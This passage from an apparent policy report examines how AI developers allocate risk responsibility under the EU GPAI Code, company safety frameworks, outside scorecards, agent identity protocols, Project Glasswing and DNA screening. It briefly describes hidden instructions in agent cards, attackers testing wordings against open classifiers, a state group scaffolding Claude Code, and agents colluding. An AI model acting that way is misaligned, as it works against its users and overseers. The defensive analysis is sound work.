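The most direct measure is to give someone the power to stop a release, but they must be able to use it even when others object. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal left the board. This shows that a board can have a legal power and be unable to use it when staff and investors object, although the dispute was not about whether a particular model was safe to release.

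A company can also separate the people who assess a risk from those who profit from the release. Suppose a launch would earn a company €200 million but might cause €20 billion of damage. If the company had to pay for all the damage, the launch would be worthwhile only if the probability of damage were below

€200 million ÷ €20 billion = 1%.

Now suppose the executive in charge of the product would get a €1 million bonus for launching and would lose €10 million in future earnings if the damage occurred. On average, the executive would gain from launching whenever the probability of damage was below 10%. These numbers are invented, but an executive in this position has a reason to lower a 5% estimate to 0.9% before the board sees it. A risk assessor whose pay doesn't depend on the launch has less reason to do so. Using a separate assessor doesn't change the executive's own incentives, so the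 executive must not make the final decision either.

Warnings can get lost before they reach the board. If an engineer's concern has to pass through four managers, and each passes it on with a probability of 0.8, the board hears of it 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, of the time. If the company adds a direct channel to the board that works half the time, independently of the managers, the chance rises to 1 − 0.59 × 0.5, or about 70%.

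None of this helps if the people responsible lack the staff, computing power or information to do the work. A risk team that gets access to a model two days before launch can do little more than read other people's test results.

### The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

Signatories of the Code must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities and who would normally hold them. The Code refers to a "management body" with executive and supervisory functions, because some countries divide these functions between separate boards. In the table, "board" means the part of this body that supervises.

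| Responsibility | Task | Usual holder | Lighter version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body | One board member |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, with operational managers under them | None |
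| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and conduct risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research, product development or similar core business | At least one executive, with no express ban on running those activities |
| Assurance | Tell the board or an independent body whether the company's processes are adequate | Someone such as a chief audit executive, with support from internal audit and, where appropriate, outside assurance | The board periodically assesses the processes itself |

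The Code makes the heads of research and product responsible for the risk because they control the work that creates it. If the chief risk officer alone were responsible, the head of research could treat safety as another department's problem.

The Code does not require exactly these arrangements, but a signatory that adopts all of them, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met the measure. One of them is the rule that the monitoring executive must not run research or product. A company could depart from that rule, but would then have to show in some other way that its division of responsibilities is clear and suitable.

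The condition is hard to meet for companies whose founders do much of the technical work. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic appointed its chief science officer as its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes sure the company follows its safety framework. An executive who both directs research and monitors its risks would not meet the condition. One argument for such an appointment is that a senior scientist understands the models and commands respect. But the same person would have to tell the board if their own research programme became too dangerous.

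The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses all three measures under Commitment 8, concentrating on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, related law and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect). Drawing on this analysis and on good practice in other safety-critical industries, it recommends priorities for implementing each measure and gives providers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

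These methods of interpretation can lead to different conclusions. Read literally, Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define and allocate responsibilities, which a clear organisation chart might do. But its purpose requires more, because a committee that never receives test results cannot provide oversight. This second reading is stronger because, under the Code, signatories should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Proportionality matters most for small companies, and the lighter versions in the table already allow for it.

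A provider that cannot do everything at once should first separate monitoring from research and product, and give the monitoring executive direct access to the board. Otherwise, the board depends on the risk owners for its picture of the risk. Under Measure 1.1, the company's safety framework must also describe how responsibilities are allocated, and the AI Office receives the framework unredacted. The regulator can therefore check what the company has promised, but it needs other evidence to find out whether the company does it.

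### What finance has learned from the three lines of defence

Measure 8.1 closely resembles the "three lines of defence" model that banks and insurers use. Operational managers are responsible for the risks they take, risk and compliance staff support and challenge those managers, and internal auditors check the work of both groups. The board oversees all three.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that internal auditors need to be independent of senior management. They report directly to the board, typically to its audit committee, so they can tell the board that the company's risk management is not working even if the chief executive would not welcome the message. Schuett suggests they could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

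According to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), most big technology companies had internal audit teams, but these often neglected the risks AI poses to society. Medium-sized research labs usually had no such team. The paper advised the big companies to extend their teams' work to AI and the labs to create a team. Some companies also had ethics boards, which could take on part of the work, typically in addition to internal audit.

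The record in finance is mixed. Banks had governance principles before the 2008 financial crisis, but these did not prevent it. According to EUbusiness's summary of the European Commission's response, boards had not overseen senior managers closely enough, often because directors lacked time and expertise. Risk management functions too often lacked authority and independence, and some shareholders pushed for more risk to raise short-term returns.

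Defenders of the three lines model can fairly reply that these banks had the departments but not the independence the model requires. This only partly defends the model, because if companies under commercial pressure tend to leave their risk officers without authority, that tendency is one of the model's weaknesses. AI companies face strong commercial pressure too.

People in finance still support the basic division of labour. FMSB (2026), a standards body for wholesale financial markets, examined how firms manage non-financial risks, such as failures of technology or conduct. It found that the more effective firms make the decision-makers closest to a risk responsible for it, while experts in a separate risk function oversee and challenge them. This finding comes from discussions with practitioners, so it reflects informed opinion rather than measured reductions in losses.

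A bank's risk officer can compare a forecast with decades of loan losses, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI models. Auditors at AI companies also need to recognise a badly designed test of, for example, a model's ability to deceive. Schuett warns that the benefits of internal audit depend on whether individuals can spot ineffective practices, and that senior management can gain undue influence over the auditors. Internal audit also slows the company down.

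Outside auditors could make up for some of these weaknesses. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. A company that hires an auditor within a few weeks may struggle to give the auditor a useful task. It would help if the auditor reported to the board rather than to the executives whose work is under review.

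### Resources

Measure 8.2 covers four kinds of resources: people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The company's management bodies must oversee how these are allocated. The amounts must be appropriate to the systemic risks, but the Code sets no minimum.

Computing power is a particular problem in AI because safety teams need the same processors that the company uses to train and sell its models. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a team working on controlling highly capable AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A fixed share at least allowed staff to notice when the company fell short, whereas a standard such as "appropriate" gives a safety team no figure to cite when it loses computing power to a product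 launch.

Companies could make the standard easier to check by setting the budget before training begins and recording every refused request to increase it. The board would learn more from a series of refused requests from the evaluation team than from the team's size.

### Risk culture and whistleblowers

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take a reasoned and balanced approach to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links leadership commitment and incentives to how risk policies work in practice.

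The Code gives seven example indicators of a healthy culture, some of which a company could fake much more easily than others. Leaders can explain the safety framework to staff, and the company can send everyone its whistleblower policy once a year, without anything else changing. It is harder to fake an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework. The other indicators are open challenge of risk decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, reporting channels that staff use and managers act on, and no retaliation against people who report.

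The number of internal reports is hard to interpret alone, because a company with no reports may have no problems, or its staff may be afraid to report them. The company should therefore compare the number with the survey results. Few reports would be a good sign if staff are confident about reporting, but a serious warning if they are afraid.

Protection from retaliation matters because employees can lose a great deal by reporting a problem. In May 2024, it became public that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. For employees with large shareholdings, that risk could be a stronger deterrent than the threat of dismissal. OpenAI dropped the practice after the disclosure.

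The Code's indicator on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace. It applies if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, so an honest mistake does not remove the protection. The wording is less clear about someone who goes to the press, because it refers to a person "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities, which could be read to include or exclude telling the general public. The Code does not reduce anyone's rights under the EU's whistleblower directive, which applies separately.

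Many employees of American developers work outside the EU, so their protection as whistleblowers depends largely on local law and company policy. California's SB-53, a law on frontier developers, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. In the UK, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists whistleblower protection as one of ten gaps in the country's approach to AI.

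Some employees leave instead of reporting concerns through internal channels. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned within about a week. Outsiders can take a resignation as a sign that something may be wrong, but it is weak evidence about what, since people leave for many reasons. The company also loses someone who might have objected to the next release.

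### Arrangements at five companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared companies' published frameworks with Commitment 8 and related parts of the Code. These frameworks date from April to September 2025.

| Company | Who decides on release | Who advises or monitors | Who oversees | Audit in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
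| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Audits of the security programme |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse decisions | Independent security audits for models at the High threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve plans once a model reaches an alert threshold | AGI Safety Council reviews how the company implements the framework | The same bodies | An example of a possible safeguard, not a formal requirement |
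| Meta | An unnamed leadership team | Research and product teams, with a wider review group if needed | Unclear | None |
| xAI | Not defined | Named owners for risks, but no separate monitoring body | None identified | None |

Some of these arrangements had changed by late 2026. Anthropic had moved from version 2.2 of its policy to version 3.4, which requires the board and the Trust to approve some risk reports, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework. In July, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that the company had also explained how its practices align with the Code. The original comparison was already partly out of date on Google DeepMind, because it took the details of the company's councils from version 2.0 of its framework rather than version 3.0.

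Anthropic and OpenAI had the clearest lines of responsibility in 2025, but they gave their safety specialists different powers. Anthropic's safety officer shared the decision with the chief executive, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could only make a recommendation, which the company's leadership could reject. OpenAI's board committee could then overrule the leadership, which was the main protection against a bad decision.

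At Meta, the research and product teams reviewed the risk assessment results for their own work. They probably understood the models best, but they also had the most to gain from a launch. A wider group joined only as needed, and the framework did not make clear who would monitor the process. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so the comparison measures it against a benchmark it had not accepted.

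xAI appointed owners for particular risks, which is useful, but its framework named nobody to check on them. It also argued that a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. Weighing benefits is reasonable, but without a named decision-maker it is unclear whose judgement would prevail.

A company may have an oversight body that its safety framework does not mention. Google, for example, could have audit and whistleblower arrangements in other policies. But the Code requires signatories to describe in the framework itself how they allocate responsibility, so the omission is still a defect.

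### How outsiders score company frameworks

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each company's score on each criterion, along with their reasons, any supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

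Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve considerably by adopting one another's practices.

This is especially true of governance, where the same exercise would have produced a score of 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still under development. Few had done so. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

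These scores measure what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. They also acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. The choice of benchmark also explains some of the low scores, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures. A score of 34% therefore does not mean that Anthropic has removed about a third of its risk.

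In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks, and another four concern governance and accountability.

| Grade, July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
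|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |

Since the previous edition in winter 2025, OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from C+ and xAI's from D, while Meta's had risen from D. The reviewers relied mostly on public evidence and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. xAI did not answer, so its grade may partly reflect what it chose not to disclose.

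Both assessments rank Anthropic first. Their agreement is not strong confirmation, because they draw on many of the same published documents, and a company that publishes more has more chances to earn credit. The scores are still useful for finding specific gaps.

### How these arrangements fail

A committee without a veto can fail even if its members do their job well. Suppose an advisory group recommends a month's delay because a model has shown unexpected skill at cyberattacks. The leadership rejects the advice the next day, and the board committee hears of it at its quarterly meeting, after the launch, even though every body has followed its written procedure. To prevent this, the company could require the board committee to approve any decision to overrule the advisory group before the release. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often leave it unclear who makes the final decision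 or has a veto.

Companies can also rewrite a requirement shortly before it applies. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the security standard for its next tier of models. The standard no longer covered insiders who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

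The change may have been sensible, since it is very hard to stop an employee whose job requires access to the weights. Anthropic also published the new version. But the timing makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether the company thought the old standard was wrong or could not meet it in time. Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that weakened commitments without clear justification.

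Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework has changed. It sets no waiting period between a change and the next release, so a company could loosen its requirements just before a launch. A company could prevent this by applying looser requirements only to models whose training has not yet started. This rule would need an exception for correcting real mistakes in the framework, and the board, rather than the team preparing the launch, should decide when to use it.

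It is harder for outsiders to document that staff do not know a policy. For example, a tester might discover on a Friday that a model can do something new and dangerous, but record it only in a team document because they have never read the framework. The release committee would then meet on Monday without the result, even though nobody had hidden it. Asking staff only whether they have heard of the framework would miss this problem. It would be better to describe such a case and ask them whom they would tell and how soon.

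### The objection that this is paperwork

A sceptic can argue that all these roles and committees produce documents without making the model any safer. Stelling and colleagues partly support this view. They conclude that current frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account, because the frameworks rely so heavily on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

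SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The law may also encourage vaguer promises, since these can reduce a company's chance of a fine. Regulators could counter this by setting minimum content for frameworks, as the Code does.

Evidence that the structure has changed decisions would be a better reply to the sceptic. A company could publish how often its risk officer or advisory group recommended a delay or stronger safeguards, how often the leadership agreed, and how long it took to act on a warning. It could remove sensitive details and let an auditor confirm the totals.

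OpenAI paused training in August 2026, but this is only partial evidence that its structure works. The pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, so it does not show that the company's internal bodies can detect a danger before an incident.

A record of overruled launches would also be incomplete evidence of whether a review committee is effective. Product teams that expect a strict review may fix problems before anyone has to object, so an effective committee could have the same record of never blocking a release as one that would approve anything.

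To tell them apart, the board could ask a small, trusted group to plant errors in draft risk assessments, such as a test run with the wrong settings or a missing result, and count how many the reviewers find before the final decision. If reviewers found seven out of ten, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 93%. The company would therefore have to repeat the exercise over several releases. It would also have to correct every planted error before anyone relied on the assessment. It should also check what happens after reviewers report a fault, because finding an error doesn't reduce risk if the launch goes ahead unchanged.

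## Measures that work through other companies, defenders and governments

A company that filters its training data, vets its customers and gives its risk officer real power may still fail to prevent harm from a competitor's model. Harm can also come from software that a customer builds around the company's own model, or from interactions between different firms' AI agents. Ecosystem measures try to reduce such harm through people the company does not control.

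### Why a provider's own controls may not be enough

One reason to work through other companies, defenders and governments is that other developers catch up. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), many companies will soon have models that match Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's filters do not limit those models.

Customers can also make a model more capable after its release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains" and describe three kinds:

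- Inference gain comes from spending more computing power on each answer. By combining many attempts, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini.
- Systems gain comes from tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use other programs and check its work. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to find a flaw unknown to a program's developers.
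- Asset gain comes from things the developer never had, such as classified data or unpublished research on pathogens.

A test before release measures the model with the scaffolding that the developer thought of. Someone else may find better scaffolding a month later, and anyone can copy it once it is public. In autumn 2025, for instance, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

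Sceptics can reply that the underlying model still limits what people can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that most of the striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, but point out that more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available models improve, even if the best possible result stays the same. This argument is convincing for harms of fixed difficulty, such as making a known pathogen, but matters less for an attack that only the very best model could support.

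When AI agents from different firms interact, they can also fail in ways that no test of a single model would reveal. They may collude, work against each other or misunderstand who is doing what. And if most firms build on the same one or two models, a subtle flaw in one of them will appear almost everywhere.

### What system builders can do

A company that builds a product on someone else's model knows which tools the product can use, whose data it handles and who its customers are. The company can block an agent from moving money, or require the agent to ask before deleting files. It can also test the finished product, whereas the model's provider sees at most individual requests, and nothing if the company runs an open-weight model itself.

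*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its offices. An improved version did much better than the first. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Tests in one office had not shown how the agent would cope with different customers.

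Most products built on a model do not make it more dangerous, so Goemans and colleagues see little point in asking the maker of a language-learning app to do frontier safety work. They would expect more of a company whose coding assistant or general-purpose agent is far more capable than the underlying model. Such a company could run its own dangerous-capability tests and add its own safeguards, and the model's provider could help by explaining what the provider's tests covered and where they fell short. It is hard to identify the few companies like this among the very large number that build on models.

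Goemans and most of the co-authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies took on more of the safety work. They do say that these duties should be in addition to the model developer's own. The law gives builders only a weak incentive, because most of the AI Act's substantive duties apply to high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an agent is not necessarily high-risk. A builder may therefore have little legal duty to reduce a risk it can strongly influence.

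Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that models run on, could in theory help detect misuse. A sudden rise in a customer's computing use, combined with a warning from an automated content check, might justify a closer look. But Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would stand out clearly enough, and privacy law and customers' contracts may forbid the monitoring.

### Tools for other people

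A large developer can build a safeguard once and give it to thousands of companies that could not afford to build their own. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers that apply any written policy the user supplies. The UK's AI Security Institute offers Inspect, free software for running evaluations, so that small companies and universities can test models without building their own tools.

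Other tools help people repair software. In May 2026, Anthropic offered qualifying security teams the instructions and scaffolding that its partners had used to search for flaws. It also sells Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests fixes. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after the launch.

How well a tool works depends on the choices of whoever sets it up. For *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) built a tool that uses a language model to screen the descriptions AI agents publish about themselves for hidden instructions and false claims. Of the nine models they tried on the same test cases, the worst caught 25.8% of the attacks and the best caught 92.3%. A small firm that picked a cheap model without testing it could have very little protection and not know it.

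Attackers can also download an open classifier and try different wordings on their own computers until one gets through. Free safety tools are therefore most useful to well-meaning companies, whose products they protect against mistakes and hostile users. A provider that lists such a tool among its mitigations should report who uses it and how well it works for them, since the number of downloads doesn't show either.

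### Identifiers and protocols for AI agents

Developers can train an agent to behave well, but strangers who deal with it have no way of knowing that they did. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with the world. The paper compares training an agent to teaching someone to drive, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras.

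The infrastructure has three functions. Attribution connects an agent's actions and properties to the agent, its user or someone else. Interaction covers how agents communicate, make commitments and accept human intervention. Response means detecting harm and putting it right, for example by reporting an incident or undoing what the agent did.

Identity binding, which is part of attribution, means confirming the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. If an agent defrauds pensioners by phone and its calls carry an identifier, investigators can find out who is responsible, much as police trace a car by its number plate. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only for legal action.

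An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools, and could include certificates about its safeguards. A website could then turn away agents without the right certificate. This would give builders a reason to add safeguards, because an agent is less useful if websites refuse to deal with it.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs work only if other people recognise them. But a company that installs a way to interrupt its agents or reverse their actions benefits immediately, even if no other company does the same, so these two measures are a sensible place to start.

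By late 2026, companies had made the most progress on communication between agents. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation released version 1.0 in March 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Under A2A, a company posts an "Agent Card", a file that describes what its agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card and hand over a task without human review.

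Few companies post these cards publicly. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards, about one per 116,000 domains. The true number of A2A agents is higher, since companies can also exchange cards through private registries.

The cards are also easy to abuse. A2A makes authentication and digital signatures optional. A signature can show who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but the claims in a signed card can still be false. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that no third party vouches for the model behind the agent or for how it behaves.

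Websites can use Web Bot Auth to check who is sending them requests. It compares the signature on each request with a registered key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use the same credentials, so the check does not prove that a language model is acting. For safety, it matters more which person or company is legally responsible for any damage. *Law at the Speed of AI* concludes that existing protocols and products do not establish this.

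Governments have started to work on identifying AI agents. NIST, the US standards agency, has an agent standards initiative that includes research on agents' security and identity. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). The paper drew over 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting the feedback in November, according to the conference programme for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). A provider writing a risk assessment in December 2026 therefore can't assume that a stranger's agent has a traceable owner.

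Incident monitoring for agents is at a similarly early stage. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but Ziosi and colleagues found that the databases use incompatible formats, which makes it hard to connect an incident to a particular model or a failed safeguard. If incident reports included agent IDs, hosts could suspend the right agent and look for others with the same fault.

### Giving defenders a head start

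Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to let defenders use a dangerous capability first. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Anthropic's model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

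To make a flaw harmless, someone has to find it, confirm it, write a fix and get users to install the fix. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster. Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, shows what happens when the later steps do not speed up. The May figures in the table come from a mailing-list post, Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself, where Anthropic (2026) counts flaws of every severity.

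| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over this period and maintainers fixed about three, so the backlog nearly tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, most of which nobody had yet reviewed. Mozilla did better because it had staff to repair its own code. Funding maintainers might therefore now reduce risk more than giving additional organisations access to the model.

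Outsiders have also questioned the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's records after almost five months. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity, who works for a security company, still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

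Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which will let others check later that nobody has changed it. Schneier also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The Firefox figures suggest a large improvement over Anthropic's earlier model, but they don't compare Mythos with other companies' models.

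If the head start ended when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), it lasted 63 days, less than the 90 days the software industry usually allows before publishing a flaw. By 22 May, 18 days before the release, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 most serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

Defenders' head start lasts until attackers get a similar model without working safeguards, and no one has established when that happened or will happen. It did not fully end on 9 June, because Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking, so defenders with the unrestricted model kept an advantage. Defenders never had a head start over the unapproved users who gained access to Mythos Preview at the start.

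In biology, companies that make DNA to order can help defend against attacks by comparing each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checking who is ordering it. This screening works even after a model has given its advice, whichever model the attacker used. Goemans and colleagues note that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers with robust screening.

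That rule does not bind an attacker with private money. Suppose suppliers with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. They would stop 76% of dangerous orders if attackers chose suppliers at random, in proportion to market share. But an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen will order from one of them, and the screening won't stop that order. To protect against such an attacker, governments need to get almost every supplier to screen.

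### Sharing threat information

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on similar models from other companies, so developers have a reason to warn one another. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

Outsiders cannot see how much the members use this agreement. A company may hesitate to tell competitors about a weakness in its product, and attackers could learn the method from a leaked warning. Developers outside the Forum may not receive warnings at all, though attackers can use their models too.

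*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a more formal system for models that companies use internally. Company testers, independent researchers or government evaluators would send a structured report of a problem to a government coordinator. The coordinator would judge how serious the problem is and whether it affects other developers, then pass it to a working group for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have agreed in advance what to do, such as cutting a model off from the network.

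The advance planning is the most useful part of the proposal, because it gives someone the job of acting on a warning. Ziosi and colleagues report that only a small fraction of AI incidents in public records led to any visible response. But no one has built the system. Mehta suggests two US agencies as coordinators and acknowledges that neither has the power to demand reports, so the system would have to start as a voluntary pilot.

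### How ready governments are

Many of these measures need a government that can receive a warning and act on it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed the readiness of 24 countries. It used 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August. The table gives the share of countries with "relatively stable arrangements" for some of the indicators.

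| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Detecting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and recovering from them | About 40% |
| Managing agents' permissions and tracing responsibility | About a third |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
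| Mitigating risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

So these countries are better prepared to notice a problem than to tell others about it or respond. High-income countries scored higher overall and made up 13 of the 24, so the world as a whole is probably less prepared than the table suggests.

The assessment covers only arrangements that countries have made public, so it could include an incident form that nobody fills in and miss a good channel that a country keeps secret. The figures still give providers reason to doubt their own risk assessments if these assume that the authorities will step in quickly.

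### Whether a provider may count protection that others supply

Suppose a provider finds that its model could help someone make a pathogen, but argues that the risk is acceptable because DNA suppliers screen orders and would refuse this one. The provider neither runs nor pays for that screening.

The argument for crediting the screening is that it prevents harm, so a risk estimate that ignored it would be too high and could lead the provider to withhold a model that would help thousands of researchers. Ignoring all outside protection is also impossible in practice, because any estimate of how many people an epidemic would kill depends on assumptions about hospitals and health authorities.

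The argument against relying on these measures is that nobody is accountable to the public for the safeguards as a whole. A DNA supplier may drop its screening to save money without telling the AI company, and if people die, each company can blame the other. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem" and argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve it.

A provider that takes credit for another organisation's measure can also cancel the measure's benefit by relaxing its own safeguards. For example, suppose a provider may let through at most 1% of the original risk, and its filter lets through exactly 1%. If DNA suppliers then introduce screening that stops 80% of what remains, the provider could claim credit for the screening and relax its filter to let through 5%. The table shows the remaining risk, assuming that attackers who beat the filter are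 no better than others at beating the screening.

| | Screening works | Screening fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 0.2% | 1% |
| Relaxed filter | 1% | 5% |

Relaxing the filter because of the DNA suppliers' screening gives the provider more freedom, but leaves the public no safer than it was before the screening existed and facing five times the risk if the screening fails. If five developers do this, one failure at the suppliers undermines all five risk assessments.

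The two sides are partly answering different questions. A provider should include outside protection when estimating how much harm its model will cause, so that the estimate is accurate. It needs a much better reason before using that protection to justify weaker safeguards of its own.

Such a reason would have to meet four conditions. The protection must already work on the route an attacker would choose, which rules out the DNA screening in the earlier example as long as a fifth of the market remains unscreened. Someone independent must have measured how well it works. Whoever runs it must have a legal or contractual duty to maintain it and to warn the provider of any change. And the provider must be able to tighten its own controls fast enough if the protection fails. The provider should also publish its risk estimate with and without the credit, so that a reviewer can see how much of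 the estimate depends on other people.

Project Glasswing would have earned little credit by this standard when Fable 5 came out. The Firefox repairs protected only people who had installed the update, and 86% of the most serious reported open-source flaws were still unpatched in late May, which left attackers many to exploit. In its May update, Anthropic did not rely on the repairs and made general release conditional on much stronger safeguards of its own.

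A hosted provider could meet all four conditions in some cases, for example by contracting with a builder that tests its product and reports changes. The developer of an open-weight model cannot meet the last condition, because it cannot tighten controls after release. It should show instead that its model would be acceptable even if the outside protection stopped working.

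## Testing whether the measures work, alone and together

A provider that wants independent measurements before it relies on DNA suppliers should be at least as strict about its own safeguards. It doesn't know whether they work until someone has tried hard to defeat them.

### Comparing the model with and without its safeguards

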